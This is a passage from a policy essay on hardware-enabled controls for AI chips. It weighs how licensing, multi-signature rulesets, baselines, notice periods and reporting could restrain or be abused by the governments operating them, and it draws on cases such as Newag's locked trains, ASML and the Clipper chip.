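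Their paper is mostly about attackers who take over the switch, so it is stronger evidence about the previous section's risks than about an operator's motives. Its point about cost applies well to chips. The human stakes are lower, because stopping an accelerator doesn't leave anyone without heat, and a data centre company can afford lawyers. But a British household can complain to a British regulator and vote against the government, while the Malaysian company has no vote in the United States. A meter also keeps working when no message arrives, unlike a licensed chip.

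### Cutting off a customer or a country

Suppose the office refuses to renew the company's licences because of a trade dispute. With seven-day licences, all 10,000 chips would stop within a week. The company would notice immediately, though it might first suspect a broken server. It could then ask other owners whether their licences were still arriving. If they were, the company would have good evidence that the office had singled it out, but no evidence of the reason.

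The company's recourse would depend on the law, which is slow. At $2 an hour per chip, it would lose $480,000 a day in rent, or about $87 million over a six-month appeal, even if it won. Anderson and Fuloria wondered whether a regulator would be so keen to control everything if it became liable for the results. An office that had to repay the $87 million would probably be more careful about refusing renewals.

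The office could cut off a whole country, such as Malaysia, by no longer accepting it as an allowed location. Everyone would notice, and the Malaysian government could protest or retaliate, which a single company can't do.

### Threatening to cut them off

A threat to withhold licences is much harder to detect than actually withholding them. An official might mention in a phone call that renewal would go more smoothly if the company dropped a certain customer. The licences would keep arriving, and no chip would have a record of the threat. The company would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because it would need another licence the following week.

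Requiring several governments to sign each ruleset doesn't remove this danger. Aarne and Petrie describe how one signatory could refuse to approve a replacement before the current ruleset expired. Every device would then lock, so the other signatories might make large concessions to get the signature. In the worst case they describe, a state that has secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips could let the ruleset expire and disable everyone else's.

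A threatened company's best protection is spare capacity on unrestricted chips, which lets it refuse a demand. A company that depends entirely on licensed chips probably can't refuse. Publicizing the threat might help if other buyers would take it as a warning, but a small company may not want to take that chance.

### Widening the purpose

In the example, the office received its powers to prevent very large training runs. A later government might use them to enforce copyright claims or to block a model whose political answers it disliked. Each change could arrive as a properly signed ruleset and might look like a small extension of the last.

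If the office published the source code, the company could see what had changed before installing the update. It still couldn't tell whether a new limit served the original purpose, particularly if officials said the reasons were secret. Refusing the update would work only until the licences ran out. The company would have to argue in court or through its own government that the office had exceeded its authority, which requires the limits of that authority to have been written down. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states explicitly restrict such systems to genuine threats to international security and keep the enforcement features off people's personal devices.

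An owner can't judge a channel only by its first use, because its purpose can change quickly even without bad intentions. In less than a year, Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, went from an optional service to a requirement for foreign cloud companies. Owners who had installed it to watch for overheating now had the same program collecting evidence for a regulator. The change was public and had a plausible reason, so it isn't an example of abuse.

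### Collecting information through compulsory reports

Anderson and Fuloria cite studies showing that detailed electricity readings can reveal which appliances a household is using, and from that when people eat or shower. Reports from chips could be similarly revealing. Suppose the office has to approve every cluster and sees one of 500 chips running for 40 days. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job could have used up to about 7 × 10²³ operations. Without seeing any of the customer's data, an official could estimate the size of the training run and when it finished, which is information a competitor would pay for.

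Aarne and Petrie argue that their design would allow only deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance, because users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. This protects users if they can refuse without penalty, but if the next licence depends on the report, a company can refuse only by shutting down.

Anonymous location checks have the same weakness. Petrie and colleagues admit in a footnote that an operator might answer only the chips that agreed to identify themselves.

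If the company could read the reports before they left the building, it could detect excessive collection, but it couldn't see what happened to the reports afterwards. If the office passed one to an American rival, the company might learn of it only from a leak, and would struggle to prove where the rival got its information. A contract or a privacy law could forbid the sharing, but somebody would still have to discover the breach before either could be enforced.

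### Favouring the operator's own firms

The office might let an American cloud company in Malaysia run clusters of 5,000 chips while limiting its local competitor to 500. Even if the office had an honest reason, such as better security at the American site, the local company would lose its largest customers.

The local company would also struggle to prove the difference. Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence proves that somebody issued it, but showing that an operator has not issued a particular licence is technically difficult. The local company would know its own terms but might never see its rival's. If it did find out, it could complain to a competition authority, although a Malaysian authority would have little power over an office in Washington.

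A formally neutral rule can also favour some parties over others. Aarne and Petrie describe a group of states agreeing to slow down a type of chip or AI model that one state outside the group mainly uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology.

### How much do general rules help?

Petrie and colleagues think a shared ruleset would be harder for an operator to abuse than case-by-case licences. If the operator used a rule against a Malaysian company, for example, the rule would also affect every other owner it covers. Those owners would have reason to side with the company, and some of them might have influence in Washington.

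This argument is strong against cutting off a single customer, and fairly strong against favouritism as long as outsiders can read the rules. It is weaker against the other abuses. A general rule can still serve a new purpose or require too much information from every owner. It also lets a signatory make a larger threat, since a ruleset that expires affects everyone at once.

The protection also depends on what counts as the same rule for everyone. A condition can single out particular companies without naming them, as a dispute over Polish trains shows.

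### The trains that stopped at rival workshops

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, sold Impuls trains to several regional railways. In 2022 the Lower Silesian Railways reported that four Impuls trains wouldn't start, according to Railway Technology, which puts the number of trains in the later dispute at 11. The railway had sent its trains to an independent workshop, SPS, for maintenance instead of to Newag. With more than half of them out of service, it had to change its timetable and find replacements, RAILTARGET reports. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one.

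SPS faced a daily contractual penalty for the delay and hired a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector. As Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes, they found several conditions in the control software that would lock a train:

- Some trains locked after standing still for more than 21 days, which a train might well do during a long overhaul.
- Some locked when their GPS position was inside areas that covered independent workshops.
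- One train locked on 21 November and again on 21 December, and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had scheduled its maintenance for November 2021.

Poland's computer emergency response team judged the findings trustworthy. Newag denies programming the locks and once suggested that competitors had tampered with the software. Yet in its lawsuit against the researchers, Newag states that they installed no modified software. By March 2026 Newag was suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for over 6.4 million zloty in one court and over 5.1 million in another, and the competition authority had opened an inquiry (Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026)).

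There is good evidence that somebody used hidden locks against paying customers in a way that favoured the manufacturer's own workshops, but it is still disputed who wrote them. The locks were probably fixed conditions in the software, since these accounts don't mention anyone sending the trains a command. The case is therefore better evidence about motives than about update channels.

The train case also shows what the owner of a secure chip would lose. Dragon Sector could read the trains' software and could unlock many of them by changing settings in the controller's memory. They left the train with the November lock unrepaired because fixing it would have meant altering the program and having the train certified again. On an accelerator with encrypted firmware and secure boot, the owner might be unable to read the rule at all, and the chip would reject a corrected version without the maker's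 signature. These protections stop smugglers from removing access rules, but they would also stop an honest owner from removing an unfair one. A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice lets the lawful buyer of a program decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, even by disabling a function, but that right helps only if the device will run the corrected program.

### Tractors in Chechnya and machines in Taiwan

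Two better-known cases involve remote shutdown. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the people who had it found that it had been locked remotely. The account is plausible, but it came from a local businessman CNN didn't name.

The dealer presumably approved, since the lock stopped the thieves from using the stolen machines. Supporters of chip licences have this kind of use in mind. But John Deere has also used its control over software against its customers' interests. According to Spider's Web, the company spent years blocking independent repairs and threatening workshops with legal action under American copyright law.

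The other case is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's only extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reassured officials of this after the Dutch government asked about the threat, according to the Bloomberg report as carried in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. The sources were anonymous, and ASML and its customer TSMC declined to comment. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* relays the same Bloomberg story, so it is not independent confirmation.

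Neither article reports that anyone has used the switch, so the case shows only a reported capability. The switch may also matter less than it seems to, because the machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML would therefore have great power over its customers even without a remote command, and the switch would mainly let it use that power faster.

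In both cases, the reported purpose is to deny equipment to people who took it by force. Neither involves a government switching off a lawful buyer's machines during a dispute, which is what the Malaysian company would have most reason to fear. That may be because few governments have had such a switch. The absence of such cases is reassuring about tractors, but it is little evidence of what a government would do with chips it considers vital to its security.

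### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement opposing controls that could disable its chips remotely "without user knowledge and consent". Besides raising security objections, Nvidia predicted that such controls would damage confidence in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner shouldn't be driving. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with phones, which owners can locate or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them.

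Transformer replies that neither checking a chip's location nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Supporters of access rules can add that a backdoor is a hidden way in, whereas a buyer could read a published rule, agree to it in the contract and have independent experts check the code. Nvidia's phrase "without user knowledge" wouldn't describe such a rule.

This answers the charge of secrecy but only part of the charge about consent. The Malaysian company might knowingly accept today's rule, but if the office can change the rule later, the company is also agreeing to conditions that nobody has written yet. Its customers may never have agreed to anything. The car comparison therefore fits an updatable lock fairly well but is a poor fit for a chip that only reports its location.

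Nvidia's 2025 statement praised software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Cloud companies that must now install Fleet Intelligence know about it, but they have to consent in order to do business with Nvidia. The software can't stop a chip, so Nvidia hasn't adopted what it opposed, but it has accepted that a maker may impose disclosed conditions after selling a product.

### What the Clipper chip shows

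The Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites as a historical example, encrypted phone calls but let the US government listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. An official needed both halves to decrypt a call.

Nvidia cites Clipper's security flaws as a warning about hackers, but the best-known flaw let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated it in 1994. The chip accepted a message only if it carried a valid access record, but it verified the record with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random records until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. A similar flaw in an access rule would let a chip's owner evade the rule.

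The comparison with Clipper is more of a problem for the reply about secret backdoors. The government announced Clipper openly, explained that it would hold the keys, and divided them between two agencies to guard against abuse. Buyers largely rejected it anyway. Disclosure lets buyers make an informed choice, which may be to buy another product.

A licence check needn't expose any data, so a company worried only about its trade secrets might accept the licence and refuse Clipper, but a company worried about being cut off would find the licence no better.

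### China's reaction

China showed how a buyer can react to the suspicion of such a lock, even though none existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia issued its statement against kill switches within a week.

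In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Around the same time, according to Transformer, China was reportedly trying to triple its AI chip production in the following year.

China had reasons besides fear of a kill switch to act against Nvidia. It had wanted its own chip industry for years, and an accusation against Nvidia helps Chinese manufacturers. The summons may also have been a bargaining move in a wider trade dispute. Whatever the motive, the company still loses the sale. A bill that required only location checks, and hadn't passed, gave a foreign government a reason or a pretext to turn buyers away, and an actual off switch would give it a much stronger one.

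China is also an unusual buyer because it is already the main target of American chip restrictions, so its reaction is weak evidence of what Malaysia or France would do.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

How much a possible cut-off costs a buyer depends on how likely the buyer thinks it is. Suppose the Malaysian company pays $300 million for chips that lose their value evenly over three years, and a cut-off would make them worthless. If the company puts the chance at 2% a year, its expected loss is about $9 million, or 3% of the price. At 20% a year, the expected loss rises to about $80 million, or 27%.

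Few companies would buy a much worse chip to avoid a 3% penalty. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading alternative, remained far behind in quality and scale. Some companies might switch to avoid a 27% penalty, especially for jobs that don't need the best hardware, and smaller penalties could have the same effect as rival chips improved.

Governments may worry less about the average loss than about losing the use of their chips all at once. If most of a country's AI chips depended on one foreign operator, a single decision during a crisis could stop them all. A government might reasonably pay for inferior domestic chips as insurance, much as some countries pay to grow food they could import more cheaply.

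Such chips are hard to build, however, and Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced ones. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, though Huawei produced an advanced phone in 2023 using chips made with older equipment. For most countries, the realistic alternatives are to buy from China, keep older American chips running, or spread purchases among suppliers so that no single operator could stop all their chips.

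Access rules could also make some sales possible. Petrie and colleagues argue that secure, verifiable chips might let the US allow exports to places it would otherwise refuse. A chip with an off switch could still be worth buying for the Malaysian company if it could get no other American chips. The incentive to go elsewhere is strongest for buyers who could otherwise have had unrestricted chips and for those who already expect Washington to cut them off. Those expecting a cutoff include the users the rule is meant to stop, but also governments that have done nothing wrong and expect to disagree with the United States in the next few years.

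## Can the power to change the rules be limited?

Some wary buyers might accept an access rule if the operator couldn't change it at will. Most proposed limits make the chip reject certain changes even when they carry a genuine signature. This usually means the operator responds more slowly to a real danger or can't repair a mistake.

### Requiring several signatures

Under k-of-n approval, a chip accepts a new ruleset only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives an algorithm in which the chip checks the signatures one by one, ignoring duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signers. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

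Suppose seven parties hold keys for the chips in Malaysia, including the American and Malaysian governments, and a change needs six signatures. Forcing a change takes k parties, so here it takes six. To work out how many can block one, let b parties refuse to sign. The other n − b can still pass the change unless there are fewer than k of them, so the smallest group that can block is:

b = n − k + 1

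If a rule change needs approval from k = 6 of n = 7 parties, any two parties can block it. The number of parties needed to force a change and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, a designer can make one harder only by making the other easier.

| Signatures required, out of 7 | Parties needed to force a change | Parties needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
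| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring six of seven parties to approve each new ruleset protects the Malaysian company well against Washington acting alone, and it also lets any two parties block a ruleset. If rulesets never expired, blocking would do little harm, because the old rules would stay in force. But if the chips stop working when their ruleset expires, those two parties can switch off every chip that uses it by refusing to sign the next one.

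### A lower threshold for renewal

Aarne and Petrie reduce this danger by separating two decisions. In their basic configuration, every approver must sign a change to the rules, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current ruleset.

If a change needs approval from c of the n parties and a renewal needs approval from only r, a group has to block the renewal as well as the change to stop the chips, and that takes n − r + 1 parties. With seven parties, c = 6 and r = 4, two parties can still veto a stricter rule, but stopping the chips takes four.

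Setting r = 1 would give more protection against refusals, since all seven would have to refuse, but one party could exploit it. Aarne and Petrie explain that after everyone signs a stricter ruleset, that party could secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there can't detect that a newer ruleset exists. Attestation would help, but a state could claim that the chips in question had been lost in transit.

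With r = 4, the cheat needs three accomplices. If six parties signed the new ruleset, only one didn't, so at least three of the four conspirators must have signed both documents. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting documents. That would stop the conspiracy whenever c + r is greater than n, because too few parties would be left that hadn't signed the change to renew the old rules alone. They leave the details of such a device to future work.

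Separate thresholds help less in a small group. With three approvers and renewal by majority, any two can threaten to stop the chips unless the third gives in.

### Who holds the keys?

Seven keys held by seven offices of one government would be little better than one key. The Clipper chip had this weakness because American agencies held both halves of each decryption key.

States could also have different numbers of votes. If a change needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few because the other states would still have the k votes they need. They expect each major state to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise agree on a rule that hurt only that state. Smaller states might share one approver's seat as a bloc. However, each extra approver slows agreement, and if all must sign, the approver most willing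 to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

Changes to the firmware that counts the signatures must also require a quorum. Otherwise, the maker could replace that firmware by itself and remove the signature requirement. The processor that counts the signatures might also contain a backdoor, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two guarantee processors, made by rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Because both processors must agree, either bloc could use its own to lock every device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes the option of three processors that decide by majority, which would keep working if one were faulty or compromised.

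Requiring few signatures for a licence protects the chips' owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that anybody's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused. But a thief would then need only one key. If there are seven keys, each with a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief can issue licences is 6.8% when one signature is enough. Requiring two signatures looks much better, because that chance falls to about 0.2% and cutting off an owner would still take six of the seven parties.

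None of this protects the company if enough key holders agree to harm it. They might do so as part of a wider bargain unrelated to the company.

### Computing that nobody can take away

A baseline ruleset limits the damage when the signatories fail to agree or agree on something unfair. A chip on its baseline would allow any computation if it could confirm that it was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Aarne and Petrie would set the cluster size at roughly the size a malicious group could obtain anyway, for example from consumer chips.

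If the limit were 100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations would take nearly eight years. The company could still serve all its smaller customers, so an official who hinted at trouble over the next renewal could threaten only the company's larger jobs.

A baseline would also make it easier for states to accept being outvoted, because they could decline to adopt the new ruleset. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power, since it would be shut out of frontier AI research for as long as it declined.

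Petrie and colleagues add a second kind of floor, the irrevocably allowed workload. An authority signs a task as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place, and the chips then allow that task permanently, even on clusters above the baseline size. If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. Owners would apply for one only if they wanted to develop their own models.

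This could protect much of the Malaysian company's business, but it is risky for the operator because a model's dangers may be discovered long after its release. The power to sign such permissions also needs a quorum, because a state that could grant them to itself could exempt its own projects from the shared rules.

The baseline's permanence is also its main technical weakness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. If a bug let a hundred small clusters exchange data freely, an owner could run all 10,000 chips together just by letting the current ruleset expire. A limit that was safe when set would also become too loose as algorithms improved. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions and might have to come later.

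### Publishing the rules and counting the signatures

Davidad would let a chip restrict its owner only under "transparently disclosed policies", with no secret way to shut down a business. He allows some exceptions, such as keeping a safety evaluation's test questions confidential, but an unfair condition could be in the part of a policy that owners can't read.

Publishing the current ruleset doesn't reveal whether the signatories have also signed another one for somebody else. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proving that a party hasn't signed something would probably take evidence from every device that holds its private key.

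An update log could use the numbered signatures described above. If Washington's signing device had published documents 1, 2 and 4, everyone would know that document 3 existed, and the company could demand to see it. But this works only if every copy of the key is in such a device. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in case someone destroys the original, so each backup would have to be in a device that kept the same kind of record, and the devices would have to coordinate their numbering.

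A log like this would be good evidence of favouritism, or that the rules' purpose had widened. The local cloud company that suspected its American rival of having a higher cap could check the log. The log would not help against a threat made in a phone call. If it covered individual licences, it might show competitors how many chips each company was running, so the public version should probably leave out names.

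Petrie proposes another kind of log as future work, in which the security blocks record the computations they have allowed. This log would help the operator monitor the owner. It shouldn't count as a limit on the operator, and it could make excessive data collection easier.

### Notice against emergency speed

A notice period gives owners time to read a new rule, test it and object. It limits the operator only if the chips enforce it, because the operator could break a promise to wait two weeks. The chips would need to count the days from a date the operator couldn't falsify, such as the date of an entry in a public log.

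Once the chips enforce two weeks' notice, nobody can change the rules faster, even in an emergency. That rules out Davidad's policy updates every ten minutes. As a compromise, a smaller quorum could impose a tested emergency cap immediately, but it would lapse after 14 days unless the full quorum confirmed it. The chips would also have to limit how often the smaller quorum could impose these caps, or it could declare a new emergency every two weeks.

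Suppose they allow two emergencies a year, and 40% of the Malaysian company's $480,000 daily rent comes from jobs above the emergency cap. If both emergencies were unjustified, the company would lose up to $5.4 million a year. That is a serious loss, but well below the $87 million it would lose in a complete six-month stoppage.

Notice of rule changes does not protect a company against a refusal to renew its licence, because a refusal requires no new rule. The time left on the current licence serves as notice instead, since the operator cannot reliably cancel a licence that the chip has already accepted. A company that always has six days left on its licences would have six days to seek legal help before they expire.

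### Promises that owners make themselves

The limits described so far all restrain an outside operator. Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments, in which owners lock their own chips to a ruleset for a fixed term, so no outside operator is needed.

Two rival companies could restrain each other without a common authority by locking their chips. Neither would want to go first, so they could take turns, locking a few chips at a time. If each had 10,000 chips and they locked 1,000 per turn, a company whose rival backed out would be at most 1,000 chips worse off. They could also renew the locks early. If each locked its chips for a year and renewed after six months, a company whose rival refused to renew would have six months' warning.

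A seller could require a commitment too. Washington might have approved the Malaysian sale only if the company first locked its chips to a 500-chip cap for three years. The company would have less choice, but it would know every restriction before paying, and Washington couldn't add more during the term.

That certainty would take away the flexibility that made updatable rules attractive to Washington. If a new danger appeared in the second year, Washington could only ask the company for a further commitment. A badly written rule would also bind the company until the term ended.

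### Damage that no message can cause

No ruleset, even one with every signature, should be able to set off a flexHEG device's separate self-destruct circuit. That way, a later update could restart any chips that a hostile update had stopped.

This is one of the more valuable limits because the rules never need the ability to destroy hardware, so the operator loses almost nothing by giving it up. But designers also have to consider indirect triggers. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) suggests a fail-safe in which electrical power holds back the destructive charge, so that a complete loss of power sets it off. This would stop a smuggler from disabling the charge by draining the device's battery before opening it. However, a long enough power failure, accidental or deliberate, could also destroy a data centre's chips without anyone touching them.

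### A layer that nobody can change

Even with all the limits above, the parties can add a kill switch or make chips report on their owners if enough of them sign. Davidad's original idea for flexHEG would prevent this by restricting future rulesets. His devices would never need to report to an authority, and nobody would need to know who owned them or where they were. Later updates could narrow the operators' powers but never widen them.

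One limit would be a bottom layer of firmware that no signature can alter, which would reject any proposed ruleset that contained a backdoor, a kill switch or a compulsory report. If it worked, it would be the strongest protection described in this section, because the company would no longer have to trust any combination of governments.

Petrie and colleagues, who include Davidad, doubt that anyone can build a permanent layer that screens new rules, at least for early devices. Nobody could correct the layer later, so any mistake that let a forbidden rule through, or blocked a necessary one, would last as long as the chip.

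Defining what the layer should forbid is also hard. It would need a formal language for rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "kill switch". If it forbade any rule that sets the cluster cap to zero, an operator could still set the cap to one, allow only the models on an empty list, or make every calculation a thousand times slower. If it forbade the chip from sending messages, a rule could still require a certificate that the owner can get only by reporting to the US government. A ban broad enough to cover all of these might also block a useful rule, such as one that requires a safety test before a large training run.

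The language therefore has to be general enough to express rules for future AI systems and simple enough for people to prove what a rule can't do. No program can work out how every other program will behave, so an unrestricted language would allow rules whose limits people couldn't prove.

Davidad is optimistic about getting software right. He says HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed between 2013 and 2017 that programmers can produce software with no exploitable bugs by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He expects AI to make this much cheaper. Formal verification is a good answer to the worry about mistakes in the code, but only a partial answer to the worry about definitions. A proof can show that the layer blocks everything on a list of forbidden rules, but not that the list includes everything an owner would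 call a kill switch.

Petrie and colleagues also see a political difficulty, because there is little guarantee that those with the power to set rules would choose to limit that power. They add that early devices would probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations, so the promised anonymity would be lost anyway.

A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, is easier to build. Voluntary updates would already have roughly this effect. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting chips that block all large computations after a serious AI incident, then adding exceptions as they learned what was safe. Buyers would know from the start how strict the rules could get. But such strict initial rules would put off most buyers unless an incident had already frightened them, and smaller computations might still become dangerous as algorithms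 improved.

### Verification without forced updates

Petrie and colleagues settle on a more modest design as the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea. The chips could prove things about their work, and perhaps accept binding commitments, but nobody could force an update on them. A chip would keep running even if its owner sent no reports.

A government could still require reports by law, but it would have to enforce the requirement through inspectors and courts, where an owner can object before anything is shut off. Britain's energy companies had hoped to avoid that kind of delay with remotely switched meters.

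The drawback is that the chips no longer prevent anything. If the Malaysian company had to report its cluster sizes every week, the US government might not learn of a forbidden 29-day run until a quarter of it was finished, and would then have to persuade or punish someone. Petrie and colleagues concede that this may fail against terrorist groups, which may not care about punishment, and against powerful states, which can resist it. Stolen chips would still work normally. Nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw, although an honest report would show that they hadn't.

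### Would states keep to a bargain?

Aarne and Petrie combine several of these limits for an international agreement. They suggest that states write limits on the system's purpose into national laws or even constitutions. Rule changes would need the consent of several states, and a baseline might protect small-scale computing. The legal limits are easy to adopt, but they depend on courts that can overrule the government.

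They also ask whether states would stay in such an agreement, using a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win the race if it doesn't, breaking the agreement is a bad bet when:

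W(1 − p)q < 1

Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as reasonable values. With these values, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. This limit depends heavily on W, and falls to about 56% if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement.

If the danger is high enough, cheating never pays, however good the cheat's chances. Setting q = 1 gives the condition p > 1 − 1/W, or one in three when W = 1.5. (The published version has p > 1/W, which is correct only when W = 2.)

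Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that assuming losing is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%. They also treat the powers as evenly matched. A state with an 80% chance of winning wouldn't join at their chosen values, but it would if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or if its rival offered enough in return.

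In the model, verification works better than enforced rules. If reports reveal cheating quickly, the other side can respond at once, which keeps q near 50%. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where somebody could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could respond, but they don't find this plausible at present. They also warn that a verification agreement could collapse very suddenly, because every side would still have plenty of unrestricted chips.

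The argument seems sound within its scope, but its numbers are guesses. It also covers only the reasons the United States and China would have to stay in an agreement. Even a stable agreement between them could treat a company in Malaysia badly.

### Which of these limits exist?

Most of the individual techniques are familiar. Software update systems already require several signatures for their most important keys, and AI chips can sign attestations. Formal verification has worked on real software, though a verified layer that checks future AI rules would be a new kind of program.

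The flexHEG reports of April 2025 give pseudocode for k-of-n approval but describe no AI chip that enforces it. The baseline ruleset, irrevocable permissions, binding commitments and permanent bottom layer also existed only as designs. The prototype mentioned in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* takes detailed power measurements, so it tests how well a device can observe a chip but provides little evidence about whether anyone can restrain the operator. Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches also leaves approval by several parties to future work.

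The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. An undated essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, still treats the hardware as something to be developed. It proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The programme would first aim for a prototype that works in realistic conditions and would leave production to industry.

### Two packages for the Malaysian company

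Suppose the company could have chosen between two sets of terms when it bought its chips.

Under a *shared ruleset*, chips don't need individual licences. Seven governments hold keys, including those of the United States and Malaysia. Six must sign any change, but four are enough to renew the current rules. Changes take effect after two weeks. If the rules lapse, the chips fall back to a baseline of 100-chip clusters.

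Under *reports and commitments*, the chips sign weekly statements of their location and cluster sizes. Nothing expires, and only the company can restrict its chips.

| Event | Shared ruleset | Reports and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wants a 500-chip cap after 18 months | It needs five other signatures. Malaysia and one ally can block it. | It has to persuade the company to lock its own chips. |
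| Washington wants to punish the company in a trade dispute | It needs three others to refuse renewal too, and every owner would then fall back to the baseline. | It can refuse future sales but can't affect the chips. |
| The company starts a forbidden training run | Once the cap is in force, the chips refuse. | The reports reveal it within a week. |
| Smugglers take the chips | The chips run under the same rules as everyone else's. | The chips run freely, unless the company had locked them. |
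| Somebody finds a flaw in the rule software | Owners must install the repair before the old version expires. | Each owner decides whether to install it. |

The company would probably prefer reports and commitments. Washington might accept them from an established business that needs future supplies. Present chips are also closer to supporting them, although the cluster reports would need new work. If Washington mainly fears a secret training run by someone it can't punish, it would have good reason to insist on the shared ruleset and wait for hardware that can enforce it.

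Neither package switches off smuggled chips. The shared ruleset can't single out a thief or the Malaysian company, because anyone can install the public renewal. Governments that wanted protection against theft would have to add individual licences. If any two of the seven governments could sign a licence, Washington still couldn't cut the company off unless five others also refused to sign.
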